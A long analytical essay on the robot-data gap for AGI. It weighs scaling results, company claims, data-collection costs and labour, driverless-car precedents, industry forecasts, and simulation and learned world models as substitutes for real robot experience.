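| Test conditions | Simpler model: gain per tenfold increase | Video-generating model: success at 100 and 50,000 hours | Video-generating model: gain per tenfold increase | Projected success at 500,000 hours |
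|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scene as in the demonstrations | 4.4 points | between 87% and 89% throughout | almost none | about the same |
| New backgrounds and table surfaces | 15.9 points | 49.1% and 73.2% | about 8.9 points | about 82% |
| New backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height | 10.2 points | 21.5% and 42.9% | about 7.9 points | about 51% |

So another 450,000 hours would add eight or nine points in unfamiliar conditions and almost nothing in familiar ones. The line isn't reliable at hundreds of millions of hours, because in the tests with new backgrounds it would pass 100 per cent at about 50 million. If it did hold under the hardest conditions, it would reach only about 77 per cent at Goldberg's 876 million hours, and 90 per cent at more than 40 billion, about fifty times his figure.

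Better methods raised success rates as much as very large increases in data did. At 100 hours, the video-generating model succeeded in 49.1 per cent of the trials with new backgrounds, against 25.2 per cent for the simpler model. In two of Ma and colleagues' other experiments, both with 1,000 hours of human video, success under the hardest conditions was 28.6 per cent in one and up to 54.1 per cent in the other. The main difference seems to be that the second varied the colours and lighting of the robot demonstrations during the final training. If so, this easy change raised success about as much as three tenfold increases in human video. An estimate of how much data is enough will probably be too high if it assumes today's methods.

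#### Results on real robots

Ma and colleagues also trained a larger model on both robot and human data and tested it on a real two-armed robot. The robot attempted 20 tasks 10 times each, using a picture of the intended result as its instruction. The tests were zero-shot, meaning that the model's training included no demonstrations of these tasks. All versions of the model learned from the same 14,618 hours of robot recordings. With no human video, the robot succeeded in 20.0 per cent of attempts. With 15,901 hours of human video it succeeded in 26.0 per cent, and with 45,938 hours in 30.5 per cent.

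Raising the success rate from 26.0 to 30.5 per cent took about three times as much human video. At that pace, another tenfold increase would add nearly 10 points, bringing the rate to about 40 per cent. However, 4.5 points is only nine extra successes in 200 attempts, which could easily be chance. Results for single tasks were also inconsistent. Between the smallest and largest datasets, the success rate for lifting a block fell from 80 to 30 per cent, while the rate for picking up and shaking a bottle rose from 60 to 90. The overall rise from 20.0 to 30.5 per cent is less likely to be chance. No version plugged a cable into a power strip or opened a drawer and put an object away in it.

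Robot data still mattered in these tests. When Ma and colleagues drew half of every training batch from robot data, success on the ten hard tasks rose from 19 to 27 per cent. They conclude that too much human video can keep a model from learning what it needs to know about its own machine. But success on the ten easy tasks fell from 42 to 31 per cent, so the overall rate fell slightly. In simulated zero-shot tests, increasing the robot data from 2,005 to 14,618 hours raised success from 2.8 to 11.5 per cent, and adding all the human video raised it only to 13.9. Human video seems to substitute very well for robot data when a robot will get a few dozen demonstrations of each task, and much less well when it will get none.

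### The company claims

The largest datasets belong to companies, whose published results outsiders can't easily check. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation data and said that data no longer limited robotics. The company reported that prediction error fell as a power law, so each tenfold increase in pretraining data cut the error by the same percentage. It also found that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than the volume.

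The 270,000 hours come from people who wear inexpensive devices that record what they do. When Generalist announced its next model, GEN-1, in April 2026, it explained that neither it nor the previous model had used any robot data in pretraining. The earlier announcement refers to "robot data", and its chart compares the hours with other robotics datasets, so a reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that robots had closed much of Goldberg's gap.

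The company had more than half a million hours of these recordings for GEN-1 and used about one hour of robot data for each task. It reports an average success rate of 99 per cent for GEN-1, compared with 64 per cent for GEN-0 and 19 per cent for a model with no pretraining. These averages match its figures for servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99 per cent on every task it has tried.

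Extra data probably explains little of the improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1. Generalist had less than doubled its hours of data, and in Ma and colleagues' experiments doubling the data added two to five points in unfamiliar conditions. The company had also changed its training methods, used reinforcement learning so that the robots improved with practice, and changed how the model runs. But the gap between 19 and 99 per cent suggests that recordings of people can supply most of what a robot needs for simple, repetitive jobs. Generalist also says it trained GEN-1 from scratch on its own data. If so, half a million hours, less than a thousandth of Goldberg's target, was enough for these jobs.

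In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, a model trained on over a million hours of first-person human video. The company calls this 170 years of waking experience, which assumes 16 waking hours a day. It is about 114 years if counted at 24 hours a day, as Goldberg does. Dyna says that performance improves smoothly with every added hour, "without hitting plateaus".

In *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, topicqueue reports training the same model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of human video. After some final training on robot data, the models scored 20, 28, 45 and 53 per cent on 14 tasks. On one task, turning a key in a lockbox, the score stayed at 0 per cent up to 100,000 hours and reached 90 per cent at a million.

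The lockbox result supports the hope that some skills will appear suddenly once there is enough data, but it also makes the overall trend look weaker. If the lockbox is one of the 14 tasks and the score is a simple average, the lockbox accounts for more than six of the eight points gained in the last step. The other 13 tasks would have nearly plateaued, improving by less than two points on average after a tenfold increase in data.

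Other groups report similar growth. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD, found robot scores still rising at 20,000 hours of human video. Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* used over 100,000 hours that people had recorded with handheld grippers, which are somewhere between a human hand and a robot. Comparisons between datasets are misleading unless it is clear who did the moving:

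| Source | Hours | Who did the moving |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg, largest general robot dataset | about 8,760 | Robots that people steered |
| Goldberg, Ambi's sorting machines | about 193,000 | Robots at work on one kind of job |
| Zheng and colleagues | 20,854 in pretraining | People; robots supplied 4 hours for alignment, and then demonstrations |
| Ma and colleagues, human video only | up to 50,000 in pretraining | People; then 50 robot demonstrations per task |
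| Ma and colleagues, zero-shot tests | 14,618 and up to 45,938 | Robots and people respectively |
| Generalist, GEN-1 | over 500,000 in pretraining | People; then about one hour of robot data per task |
| Dyna Robotics | up to 1,000,000 in pretraining | People; then some robot data |

The largest totals come from people, so they count towards the weak necessity claim, which allows records of human action, but not towards the physical-experience claim, which requires machines to act. Counting only data from robots, robotics hasn't moved very far from Goldberg's one year. But the results make the physical-experience claim harder to believe. If a robot can learn to fold boxes mostly from recordings of people, it would be odd if an AI needed enormous amounts of robot work to reason well about boxes.

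All of these systems still needed some robot data, and the zero-shot results are poor. A defender could cite both facts, but they support only a requirement for a modest amount of robot experience, which is much less likely to delay AGI by decades.

### Why logarithmic returns can support both sides

Someone who expects robots to improve quickly can point out that the curves are still rising. In the log-linear view, even Goldberg's gap is manageable, because going from one year of data to 100,000 years takes only five tenfold increases. Going from Dyna's million hours to 100,000 years, which is 876 million hours, takes about three. Companies have already made the next tenfold increase for academic researchers, from 50,000 hours to 500,000.

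Someone who expects slow progress can point to how much more data each gain requires. Going from 50,000 to 500,000 hours adds the same number of points as going from 100 to 1,000, but it takes 450,000 more hours instead of 900, which is 500 times as many. The success rates are also low for machines meant to do useful work. On RoboDojo, a harder simulated test than RoboTwin, Ma and colleagues' model completed 14 per cent of its attempts after training on 50,000 hours of human video and 100 robot demonstrations for most of the tasks.

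Which side is right depends on how the supply of robot data grows. On a log-linear curve, performance rises by b points each time the total amount of data grows tenfold. If that takes k years each time, performance rises steadily, by b points every k years. If the total instead grows by the same number of hours each year, progress slows almost to a halt.

Suppose, for illustration, that b stays at 7.9 and a robot has to go from 42.9 to 90 per cent under RoboTwin's hardest conditions. That would take about six tenfold increases in data. If data grew tenfold every year, this would take six years, and if it grew tenfold every five years, it would take thirty. If developers only added another 50,000 hours each year, it would take roughly 870,000 years. Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years similarly assumes a constant rate, and whether that assumption is reasonable depends on investment and data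 collection.

Even a good forecast of RoboTwin scores wouldn't show how much data AGI needs. Generalist writes that machines need to experience the physical world before "all the knowledge on Wikipedia can finally make sense", which is a version of the claim that AGI needs a body. But its evidence is about folding boxes and packing phones. To test the claim, researchers would have to train the same language model on different amounts of recorded action and see whether it improves on problems that involve no robot, such as explaining why a machine jammed or planning a building site. If its scores rose with the hours of recordings, the curve would give a first estimate of how much physical experience AGI needs. If they didn't, the number of hours would matter for robots but not for forecasts of AGI whose definition excludes physical work.

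## How fast robot data and investment are growing

Goldberg's estimate of 100,000 years assumes that robot data collection never speeds up. Companies can speed it up mainly by paying people to record their own movements with cameras and other sensors, paying people to steer robots, and recording robots at work. Recordings of people are the cheapest, but only data from steered and working robots counts towards the physical-experience claim.

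### People wearing cameras

The Californian company Micro1 has about 4,000 people filming household work in 71 countries. According to Yang (2026), in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, each person wears a phone on a head strap, picks from a list of chores such as cooking, gardening and pet care, and submits at least ten hours of video a week. Together they send more than 160,000 hours a month, or about 480 hours a year each. Chen reports a similar rate in *Take Ten-Thousand*, an essay on China's data collectors: 1,000 workers recorded over 250,000 hours for the company Generalist in six months, or about 500 hours a year each.

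Recording Goldberg's 876 million hours would take 175,000 people ten years at 500 hours a year each. Recruiting that many people looks possible, since over 100,000 residents of Suqian, the home town of JD.com's founder, have signed up to film themselves for the company. JD.com wants more than 5 million hours by 2027 and 10 million by 2028. It could reach the first target with only about 50 hours from each person who signed up.

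Raw video has also become cheaper. A supplier quoted in The Business Times' *机器人数据淘金热为何时日无多*, a report from Singapore on the trade, says the price fell within a year from $6–10 an hour to $2–3 as competitors found cheaper workers. At the lower price, 876 million hours would cost about $1.8 billion to $2.6 billion.

Usable video is much more expensive. An anonymous industry expert told Chen that an hour of raw data costs around 100 yuan (about $14) to collect, and an hour of usable data 500 to 700 yuan ($70 to $100). At the price for usable data, Goldberg's target would cost $60 billion to $90 billion. Estimates of how much footage is usable vary widely. The founder of one data company told Yang that about half of what his contractors submit is good enough. In The Business Times' *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time*, the head of a Singapore robotics firm puts it at five minutes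 or less in every hour, because video alone doesn't show how hard a worker is gripping something. He probably applies a stricter standard, since he wants recordings that include touch.

Some published targets look unrealistic at these prices. Chen reports that Build AI has raised over $30 million and wants to collect more than 1 billion hours by 2028. That funding comes to about three cents an hour, so the company would need roughly 65 times as much money even at the lowest market price.

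Collectors' pay depends heavily on where they live. Jacobs's *Gig workers are getting paid to film their daily chores* reports that people in Los Angeles earn about $80 for two hours of usable footage. Valori's *Filmare i propri gesti per addestrare i robot* (2026), an Italian article, gives hourly pay of 20 yuan for a woman in Shandong and 250 rupees for one in Chennai, both under $4. It also describes a Guardian investigation of six Indian factories where workers who wore cameras received no payment, although the footage went to technology companies. Part of the cheap supply therefore depends on practices that a consent law could stop.

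Recording more hours in the same place soon stops helping. The head of a company that makes cameras for this work told The Business Times that after a few days on an assembly line there may be nothing new to record, because factories are designed to prevent surprises. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that a small, varied dataset can do better than its size suggests. A million hours from a hundred factories could be less useful for training a robot than 100,000 hours from thousands of kitchens.

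### People steering robots

Teleoperation records exactly what a robot did, in a form the same robot can repeat. Its biggest drawback is cost, according to the Construction Physics essay *How to Train Your Robot*, since every recording takes a robot and a person to control it. Operators usually can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes their movements clumsy, and developers discard much of the resulting data. Chen adds that one set of equipment can cost hundreds of thousands of yuan and that operators suffer fatigue and joint pain.

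Goldberg complains that eight hours of this work yield only eight hours of data (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*). Often they yield less. According to Reuters, operators at some Chinese facilities may have to repeat a movement more than 50 times to get one clean recording. Spirit AI, a Beijing company that makes humanoids, told Reuters that its models improved faster on "dirty data" with more varied movements. If other developers confirm this, they could keep many of the recordings they now throw away.

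China has built many training grounds for this purpose. Global Times' *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (2026) describes a Beijing centre with over 150 robots that has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside customers. That is about 200 hours per robot, though the centre also produces data for its own use. By the end of June, China had more than 70 such training grounds and was planning or building another 46. If all 116 produced 30,000 hours a year, they would add about 3.5 million hours a year and take 250 years to reach Goldberg's target.

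A second centre gives a rough check on the 30,000 hours. Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) reports that 40 trainers there produce over 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, but doesn't give the length of a piece. If each piece is one attempt at a 10-to-30-second activity, the length Holson describes, the centre records between 56 and 167 hours a day, or roughly 14,000 to 42,000 hours over 250 working days.

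Public robot datasets are still small. Davison reports in *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* that the largest research datasets held a few tens of hours around 2023, when 21 institutions pooled their recordings into a collection of about 2,000 hours. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* puts the largest open dataset at 3,500 hours in September 2026. After the 2023 jump, then, the largest public collection less than doubled in about three years.

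Companies have much more data. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, told Davison that it had collected more than 100,000 hours in 2025 with teleoperators and self-directed robots in homes, shops and workplaces. Jacobs calls the same 100,000 hours "footage", so some of it may show people instead of robots.

### Robots at work and the data flywheel

A data flywheel starts when robots are good enough to do paid work. Developers use the robots' recordings to train a better model, which attracts more customers, and the robots working for those customers record more data. The developer then needs no trainers to produce data, because customers pay for the robots' time. Construction Physics expects working robots to become the largest source of robot data eventually. Physical Intelligence, the company that completed most of Holson's tasks, is testing the idea at a chocolate factory, where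 a robot does real work and the company uses the recordings to improve its model.

Deepak Pathak, who runs the robot-software company Skild, described a "chicken-and-egg problem" to Understanding AI. Customers won't take robots that aren't useful yet, and making robots useful takes a lot of data. Companies therefore first need data from a source other than customers' robots, so they are paying for head cameras and teleoperation. The New York startup Shift offered free apartment cleaning by cleaners who wore cameras under the brims of their caps.

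Ambi Robotics got past this problem by choosing an easy job, sorting parcels. Its robots gathered more than five years of operating data per calendar year. *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025), the abstract of a talk at MIT, claims that this closes the data gap for "a practical subclass of robot skills". That subclass is narrow. The robots sorted 100 million parcels in 200,000 hours, or about one every seven seconds. They handled boxes and bags of many shapes but did almost nothing except pick them up and put them down.

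Ambi is good evidence that a flywheel can work commercially, but weak evidence that a flywheel leads to general ability. The company's success may even work against generality, because a customer that buys a sorting machine wants it to sort, so the robot collects little data on other tasks. To get varied data from working robots, a company needs many kinds of customer, or a robot that does many jobs in one place, as a home robot would.

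The number of robots is growing quickly. AgiBot, a Chinese maker of humanoids and other robots, had built 15,000 by June 2026 (Jungco, 2026, *AGIBOT Rolls Out 15,000th Robot, Reaching Historic Milestone*). It shipped 9,700 in the first half of 2026, according to a market researcher cited in Ang (2026), *Humanoids will have their ‘GPT-3.5’ moment within 5 years*. If both figures are right, most of the robots AgiBot has made are less than a year old.

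If all 15,000 robots worked eight hours a day, 250 days a year, and recorded everything, they would produce 30 million hours of data a year and reach 876 million in 29 years. Working 16 hours a day, 350 days a year, they would take about ten years. So one manufacturer's robots could in principle close the gap in 10 to 30 years. But Construction Physics noted in October 2026 that very few AI-controlled robots were doing anything like real work, and the little data they recorded was highly repetitive.

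### How much data exists

Wang Xiaogang, the chairman of the Chinese company ACE Robotics, gave a much lower estimate of how much data already exists. In Reuters' *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026), he said that the whole industry had collected roughly 100,000 hours over several years, and that ACE expected to collect tens of millions of hours within two years by fitting production-line workers with light sensors.

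Wang's estimate of 100,000 hours for the industry conflicts with almost every other figure. Scale AI claims more than that for one year, Generalist claims half a million hours, and Dyna claims a million. City News Service's *Shanghai's Maniformer Surpasses 1 Million Hours of Physical AI Data* reports another million from a Shanghai startup with over 20,000 wearable recording devices in use. In November, Nvidia released a public dataset of human movement as large as Wang's estimate, taken from its own million-hour collection, according to O'Shei's (2026) *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*. The dataset pairs first-person video with head and hand tracking.

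Wang may have meant only recordings from robots, or only data of a quality that ACE would use. Even so, his figure looks too low unless he also excludes most of Scale AI's data. A low figure also suits his company, because it makes ACE's plan look more valuable. A broker's report cited in the Global Times article is closer to the other figures. It estimates that 10 million hours or more are needed and that under 5 per cent of that exists, or fewer than 500,000 hours.

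ACE's target of tens of millions of hours isn't absurd. If that means 20 million, a workforce of 40,000 could record it in a year at 500 hours each. ACE also plans to put robots in 10,000 shops within two years. One robot in each shop, running 14 hours a day, would add about 50 million hours a year, but for almost all of that time the robots would be handling the same goods on similar shelves.

### How long the gap takes to close

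If the stock of data grows by a constant percentage instead of a constant number of hours, each doubling takes the same time. Growing from S hours to a target of T hours takes log₂(T/S) doublings, which is 9.8 for growth from one million hours to 876 million. The table multiplies the number of doublings by the time each one takes.

| Starting stock and target | Doublings | Years if the stock doubles every six months | Years if it doubles every year | Years if it doubles every two years |
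|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million hours (the largest human datasets) to the broker's 10 million | 3.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 1 million hours to Goldberg's 876 million | 9.8 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 19.5 |
| 100,000 hours (Scale AI's 2025 collection) to 876 million | 13.1 | 6.5 | 13.1 | 26.2 |
| 3,500 hours (the largest open robot dataset) to 876 million | 17.9 | 9.0 | 17.9 | 35.9 |

With exponential growth, the doubling time matters far more than the starting point. Someone who doesn't count human video and starts from 100,000 hours instead of one million needs 3.3 more doublings, which take less than two years if the stock doubles every six months. The gap from one million hours closes around 2031 if the doubling time is six months and around 2046 if it is two years. For a person who expects everything else that AGI needs by 2035, the later-of-two-dates formula gives no delay in the first case and a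 delay of about eleven years in the second.

The result is very different if the rate of collection stays constant, as Goldberg assumes. Micro1 collects nearly two million hours a year, and at that pace it would take more than 450 years to reach 876 million.

#### Which doubling time to expect

Recent growth supports a doubling time of about six months for recordings of people. Generalist's dataset grew from 270,000 hours in November 2025 to more than half a million in April 2026, almost doubling in five months. Construction Physics cites an estimate that language models' training datasets have also doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. That precedent is a limited guide to robot data, because language model developers were downloading text that people had already written, whereas somebody has to make each hour of robot data.

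Investment has grown more slowly than Generalist's data. Venture capitalists invested nearly $12 billion in humanoid startups in the first eleven months of 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Dealroom figures that Lichtenberg reports. State of AI's *why we were wrong about humanoids*, a review of a failed forecast that such investment would trail off, gives about $3 billion for 2025 and $1.4 billion for 2024. The two sources probably count different deals, because $12 billion is four times State of AI's 2025 figure, but both show investment at least doubling each year. Neura Robotics alone may match the 2024 total with a funding round that GTAI's *Robotics Company Sets New German VC Financing Record* (2026) puts at up to $1.4 billion.

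If spending on data doubled every year and prices stayed the same, the stock of data would eventually double every year too. In the past year prices fell to about a third of what they were, so doubling spending would have bought roughly six times as many hours, a doubling about every four or five months. That pace can't last long, because collectors' wages limit how far prices can fall. Most investment also goes to things other than data, such as hardware, salaries and computing.

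The last doubling is the hardest. If the stock doubled every six months, developers would need to add 438 million hours in the final half-year. At 250 hours per person, that would take 1.75 million people recording at once, more than 400 times Micro1's workforce. The ten-year column is easier to believe because the final doubling would be spread over a year, and by then working robots could be doing some of the recording.

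Investors could also lose interest before then. State of AI concedes that its doubts about deployment may still prove right, since investors put in money without proof that customers want the product. A collapse in funding would probably lengthen the doubling time more than any technical problem with collecting data.

### Driving as a precedent

Driverless cars are the closest existing example of a well-funded fleet that gathers data as it works. The project that became Waymo began at Google in 2009 and first offered the public rides with nobody at the wheel eleven years later, in 2020, near Phoenix. Six years after that, the service still covers only parts of certain cities.

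Waymo's recent growth is substantial but uneven. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from the state regulator to count 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026, about 357,000 a week. That was 50 per cent more than a year earlier, but only 8 per cent above the previous weekly peak in April. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, and rides in the third quarter were 3 per cent lower than in the second. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company announced the expansion in October, in markets including Nashville and San Diego.

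A flywheel should also make the cars better, but the evidence for that is mixed. Collisions fell to 6.0 per million miles in the third quarter, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable figures. But Waymo's staff helped cars remotely 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter, though two quarters are too few to show a trend.

TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports that Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles with only passengers aboard, and that it passed 100 million in 2025. Its total has therefore doubled in one to two years. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 200 million miles is about 10 million hours, around one per cent of Goldberg's target. Driving needed far less data than that target, but it is a single skill in which the aim is to avoid touching anything.

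Tesla started later but moved faster. Its first taxi service began in Austin in June 2025, with safety drivers in the cars, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). By September 2026 it had removed them from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area and reported a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 about six weeks before. In November it had 1,507 driverless vehicles registered in Texas, compared with Waymo's 1,321, though a registered car isn't necessarily carrying riders (Teslarati, *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*, 2026).

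Tesla's driverless miles more than doubled in six weeks because they started from almost nothing, while Waymo's much larger California service took a year to grow by half. Growth in robot data might also slow as the total gets larger. If so, a forecast that extends today's doubling time through all 9.8 doublings will give too early a date.

Driverless cars can also be too pessimistic a precedent for robots. A driverless car has to be extremely safe before it carries its first passenger, and regulators can stop it. A robot that folds towels in a laundry can fail often and still earn money, so it could start collecting data on the job, and improving from it, at a much lower level of skill.

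Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that developers should aim first for robots useful enough that people want them, then let the robots improve through practice and correction on the job. A robot that makes a mistake with a shirt can usually try again, while a self-driving car may not be able to recover from a mistake. He also thought that perception and common sense had improved greatly since Google began working on self-driving cars. His median estimate for when a robot could run a household without help was about five years, or 2030.

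Levine's argument explains why robots could spread faster than cars, but his company's progress will depend on that argument being right. A year after the interview, Physical Intelligence's chocolate-factory trial was still an experiment. His date remains possible, but the flywheel has barely started and would have to speed up a great deal by 2030.

### What the robot companies forecast

The several forecasts published by Chinese companies all come from people with a financial interest in them. ACE wants to list its shares as early as the rules permit, AgiBot is considering a listing in Hong Kong, and Spirit AI has raised over $670 million since 2024. AgiBot's co-founder Yao Maoqing also runs Maniformer, the startup with the 20,000 recording devices, so he profits if people believe that more data will bring a breakthrough. The dates come from Reuters and Ang.

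| Company | Expected breakthrough in robot models | What comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Spirit AI | around mid-2027 | homes in at least eight years, so 2034 or after |
| ACE Robotics | by the end of 2027 | broad commercial use four to five years later, so about 2032 |
| Unitree | two to three years away at the earliest, so 2028 or 2029 | no date given |
| AgiBot | three to five years away, so 2029 to 2031 | no date given |

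The breakthroughs in the second column are modest compared with AGI. Yao compares his to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, which he says could do everyday tasks 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Spirit AI already reports a 90 per cent success rate for simple tasks in tidy, predictable living rooms, but its chief scientist, Gao Yang, says its robots still struggle to unscrew bottle caps.

Getting from there to reliable work takes many hours even for one job. AgiBot says its robots completed 99.99 per cent of more than 64,000 factory tasks during a six-day livestream in June. Yao told a conference that the result had taken a month of eight-hour sessions in the middle of the night. A month is short, but a household has hundreds of different jobs and no engineers on hand to help the robot learn them.

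Spirit AI has around 1,000 contractors who wear recording equipment in homes and on production lines. If each recorded 500 hours a year, they would add half a million hours annually, and the company would still have fewer than five million hours by 2034 unless it hired many more contractors. Gao's date for homes is within about a year of the one from Brooks, who expects an affordable robot that can get around almost any American home no earlier than 2035. Because the two men have opposite incentives, their similar dates make a date before the mid-2030s look optimistic.

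Those dates matter for the definitional claim if AGI must be able to do housework. They matter less for the physical-experience claim, because robots could gather most of that experience in factories, shops and training centres years before people trust them to work in homes.

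## Simulation and learned world models as substitutes for real robots

The estimates of the data gap so far count hours that a person or robot spends in the physical world. Thousands of simulated robots can instead gather experience at the same time on computer chips. If that experience were good enough, needing a body would delay AGI much less.

A stock of one million hours of data would have to double 9.8 times to reach Goldberg's 876 million. If simulation supplied 90 per cent of the target, real robots would have to supply 87.6 million hours. That would take 3.3 fewer doublings, saving a little over three years if the stock doubles every year. If simulation supplied 99.9 per cent, real robots would have to supply 876,000 hours, which AgiBot's 15,000 robots could record in under two weeks of eight-hour days.

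These savings depend on simulation supplying every kind of experience. If it can teach a robot to stack blocks but not to fold cloth, developers still need hours of real folding, however many hours of stacking they simulate.

### How a robot learns in simulation

A physics engine is a program that tracks the position, speed and mass of every object in a scene and calculates, many times a second, how forces will change the objects' motion. Another program draws what the robot's cameras would see. Developers use the two to train a policy, a network that chooses a robot's actions based on its camera images and instructions.

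*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the process for a policy called MolmoBot:

1. The developers took over 200,000 ready-made indoor scenes and put objects in them for the robot to handle.
2. They varied the conditions at random, including the lighting, surface textures, friction, the objects' resistance to being moved, and the position of the cameras.
3. A planning program tried different grasps until one worked, then carried out the movement. It produced 1.7 million demonstrations.
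4. The policy learned to imitate them.
5. The developers ran the policy on a physical robot without any further training.

Roboticists call the second step domain randomisation. No simulator has exactly the right friction, but a policy that works across a wide range of frictions will probably work with the real one too. Other developers replace the planning program with reinforcement learning, which lets the policy try different actions and adjusts it according to how well they score.

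The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a robot trained in simulation is used in the physical world. Goldberg accepts that the gap is small for robots that fly or walk, and even for those that do backflips. The gap is probably small because these robots have little contact with objects. A drone touches only air, and a walking robot can correct a slightly misplaced step with the next one.

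### Why handling objects is harder

Goldberg calls simulation "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation. The edges and surfaces where a gripper and an object touch keep changing as they move, materials bend by tiny amounts, and friction depends on microscopic roughness. All of this is extremely difficult to measure and model, so a simulation can look perfect and still be physically wrong. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

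A year later, Gao Yang of Spirit AI was less critical, telling Reuters that simulators model rigid bodies well but that flexible objects such as electric cables remain a problem. Spirit AI trains almost entirely on real data, while many of its competitors use simulation to save money. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise*, a post on Nvidia's blog, that simulation now helps researchers teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. Nvidia sells the chips that run simulators, so it has an interest in the claim. The two accounts may be compatible, because the plug on a cable is rigid, and a robot could learn in simulation to insert it, even if the simulator models the wire inaccurately.

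Policies trained in simulation vary widely in how well they work on real robots. In *HyperSim* (2026), a policy trained in a basic simulator succeeded 5 per cent of the time. The paper suggests that when nothing moves unexpectedly in the demonstrations, a policy learns to rely on the starting positions and ignore what its cameras show later. More realistic scenes and a few real demonstrations helped. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports 35 per cent success after about 800 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones. An older type of policy did worse with 10 or 50 real demonstrations, but there were only 10 trials per task.

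MolmoBot is the best evidence that simulation can be enough for some handling jobs. It succeeded in 79.2 per cent of 120 attempts to pick up objects and put them down, in four real settings at two institutions. π0.5, a leading policy from Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 39.2 per cent, although its developers had trained it on over 10,000 hours of real data. If MolmoBot's simulated demonstrations lasted 10 to 30 seconds each, they total 4,700 to 14,000 hours, so its dataset was probably not much larger than π0.5's.

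Only part of MolmoBot's lead comes from the simulated data. The researchers also trained a copy of π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, on their simulated demonstrations, and it succeeded 46.5 per cent of the time. This beat the original π0 by a wide margin, which is good evidence that the simulated data helps. But MolmoBot succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time, and since both models learned from simulation, the difference must come mainly from MolmoBot's design.

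The results were worse for doors. A version of MolmoBot specialised for opening them succeeded 77.7 per cent of the time in simulation, but in only 2 of 9 attempts on a real robot. Nine attempts are very few, and hardware faults interfered with them. The simulator also handles only rigid objects and things with joints, such as drawers, so MolmoBot offers no evidence about cloth or cables. According to the paper, reliable use may require data from the place where the robot will work.

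Real data can also improve the simulator. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), AI agents designed robots to cross obstacles and tested the designs in simulation. None of the initial designs that passed in simulation could cross the real obstacles. With a simulator learned from real data, 73 per cent of the simulated passes on the first two levels of difficulty also succeeded in reality, and redesigning the robots after watching videos of their failures raised this to 93 per cent. The paper concludes that "the reality gap shrinks only with real data". MolmoBot is a counterexample for picking up rigid objects, but the conclusion may be right for harder tasks.

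### World models that learn from recordings

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next. Given camera images and the movements a robot is about to make, it generates the images that should follow, or a more compact description of the future state. Programmers don't have to write equations for cloth, because the network can learn how cloth moves from videos. However, it may have learned nothing about situations missing from its training recordings, and it can generate events that are physically impossible.

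Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, trained a robot policy inside such a model. The policy had already learned from real demonstrations. The researchers then improved it as follows:

1. They gave it a single image of a scene and an instruction, such as "open the drawer".
2. The policy chose a movement, the world model generated the next images, and the policy responded to those, for up to 40 steps.
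3. GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, watched the generated video and judged whether the robot had completed the task, giving 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. After eight attempts at the same task, they adjusted the policy to make the better attempts more likely.

The adjustment depends on how each attempt compares with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

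If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.46. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.6 and each failure about −0.5. The researchers discarded groups in which all eight attempts succeeded or all eight failed, because comparing them is useless. Training took one to two days on four Nvidia chips.

They compared three policies on a real robot arm, with 50 attempts per task. One was trained only to imitate real demonstrations. The other two started from that policy and then practised, one in a conventional physics simulator and the other in the world model.

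| Success on the real robot | Real demonstrations only | Plus practice in the physics simulator | Plus practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |
| Average | 28.5% | 45% | 67.5% |

The comparison favored the physics simulator in one respect, because the simulator included copies of these four tasks and the world-model training did not. But the policy completed most tasks in the simulator too rarely to learn from a simple success-or-failure score, so the researchers had to use a different scoring method there. The comparison was also narrow, since it covered only four easy tasks.

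Practising in a world model that started from a single image of the test scene raised the policy's success rate at closing the drawer from 62 to 100 per cent, although the policy generally became worse at other tasks. The world model had learned from about 2,000 hours of robot recordings that 21 institutions pooled in 2023. So the practice still depended on robots, even though a modest amount of robot data supported a great deal of it.

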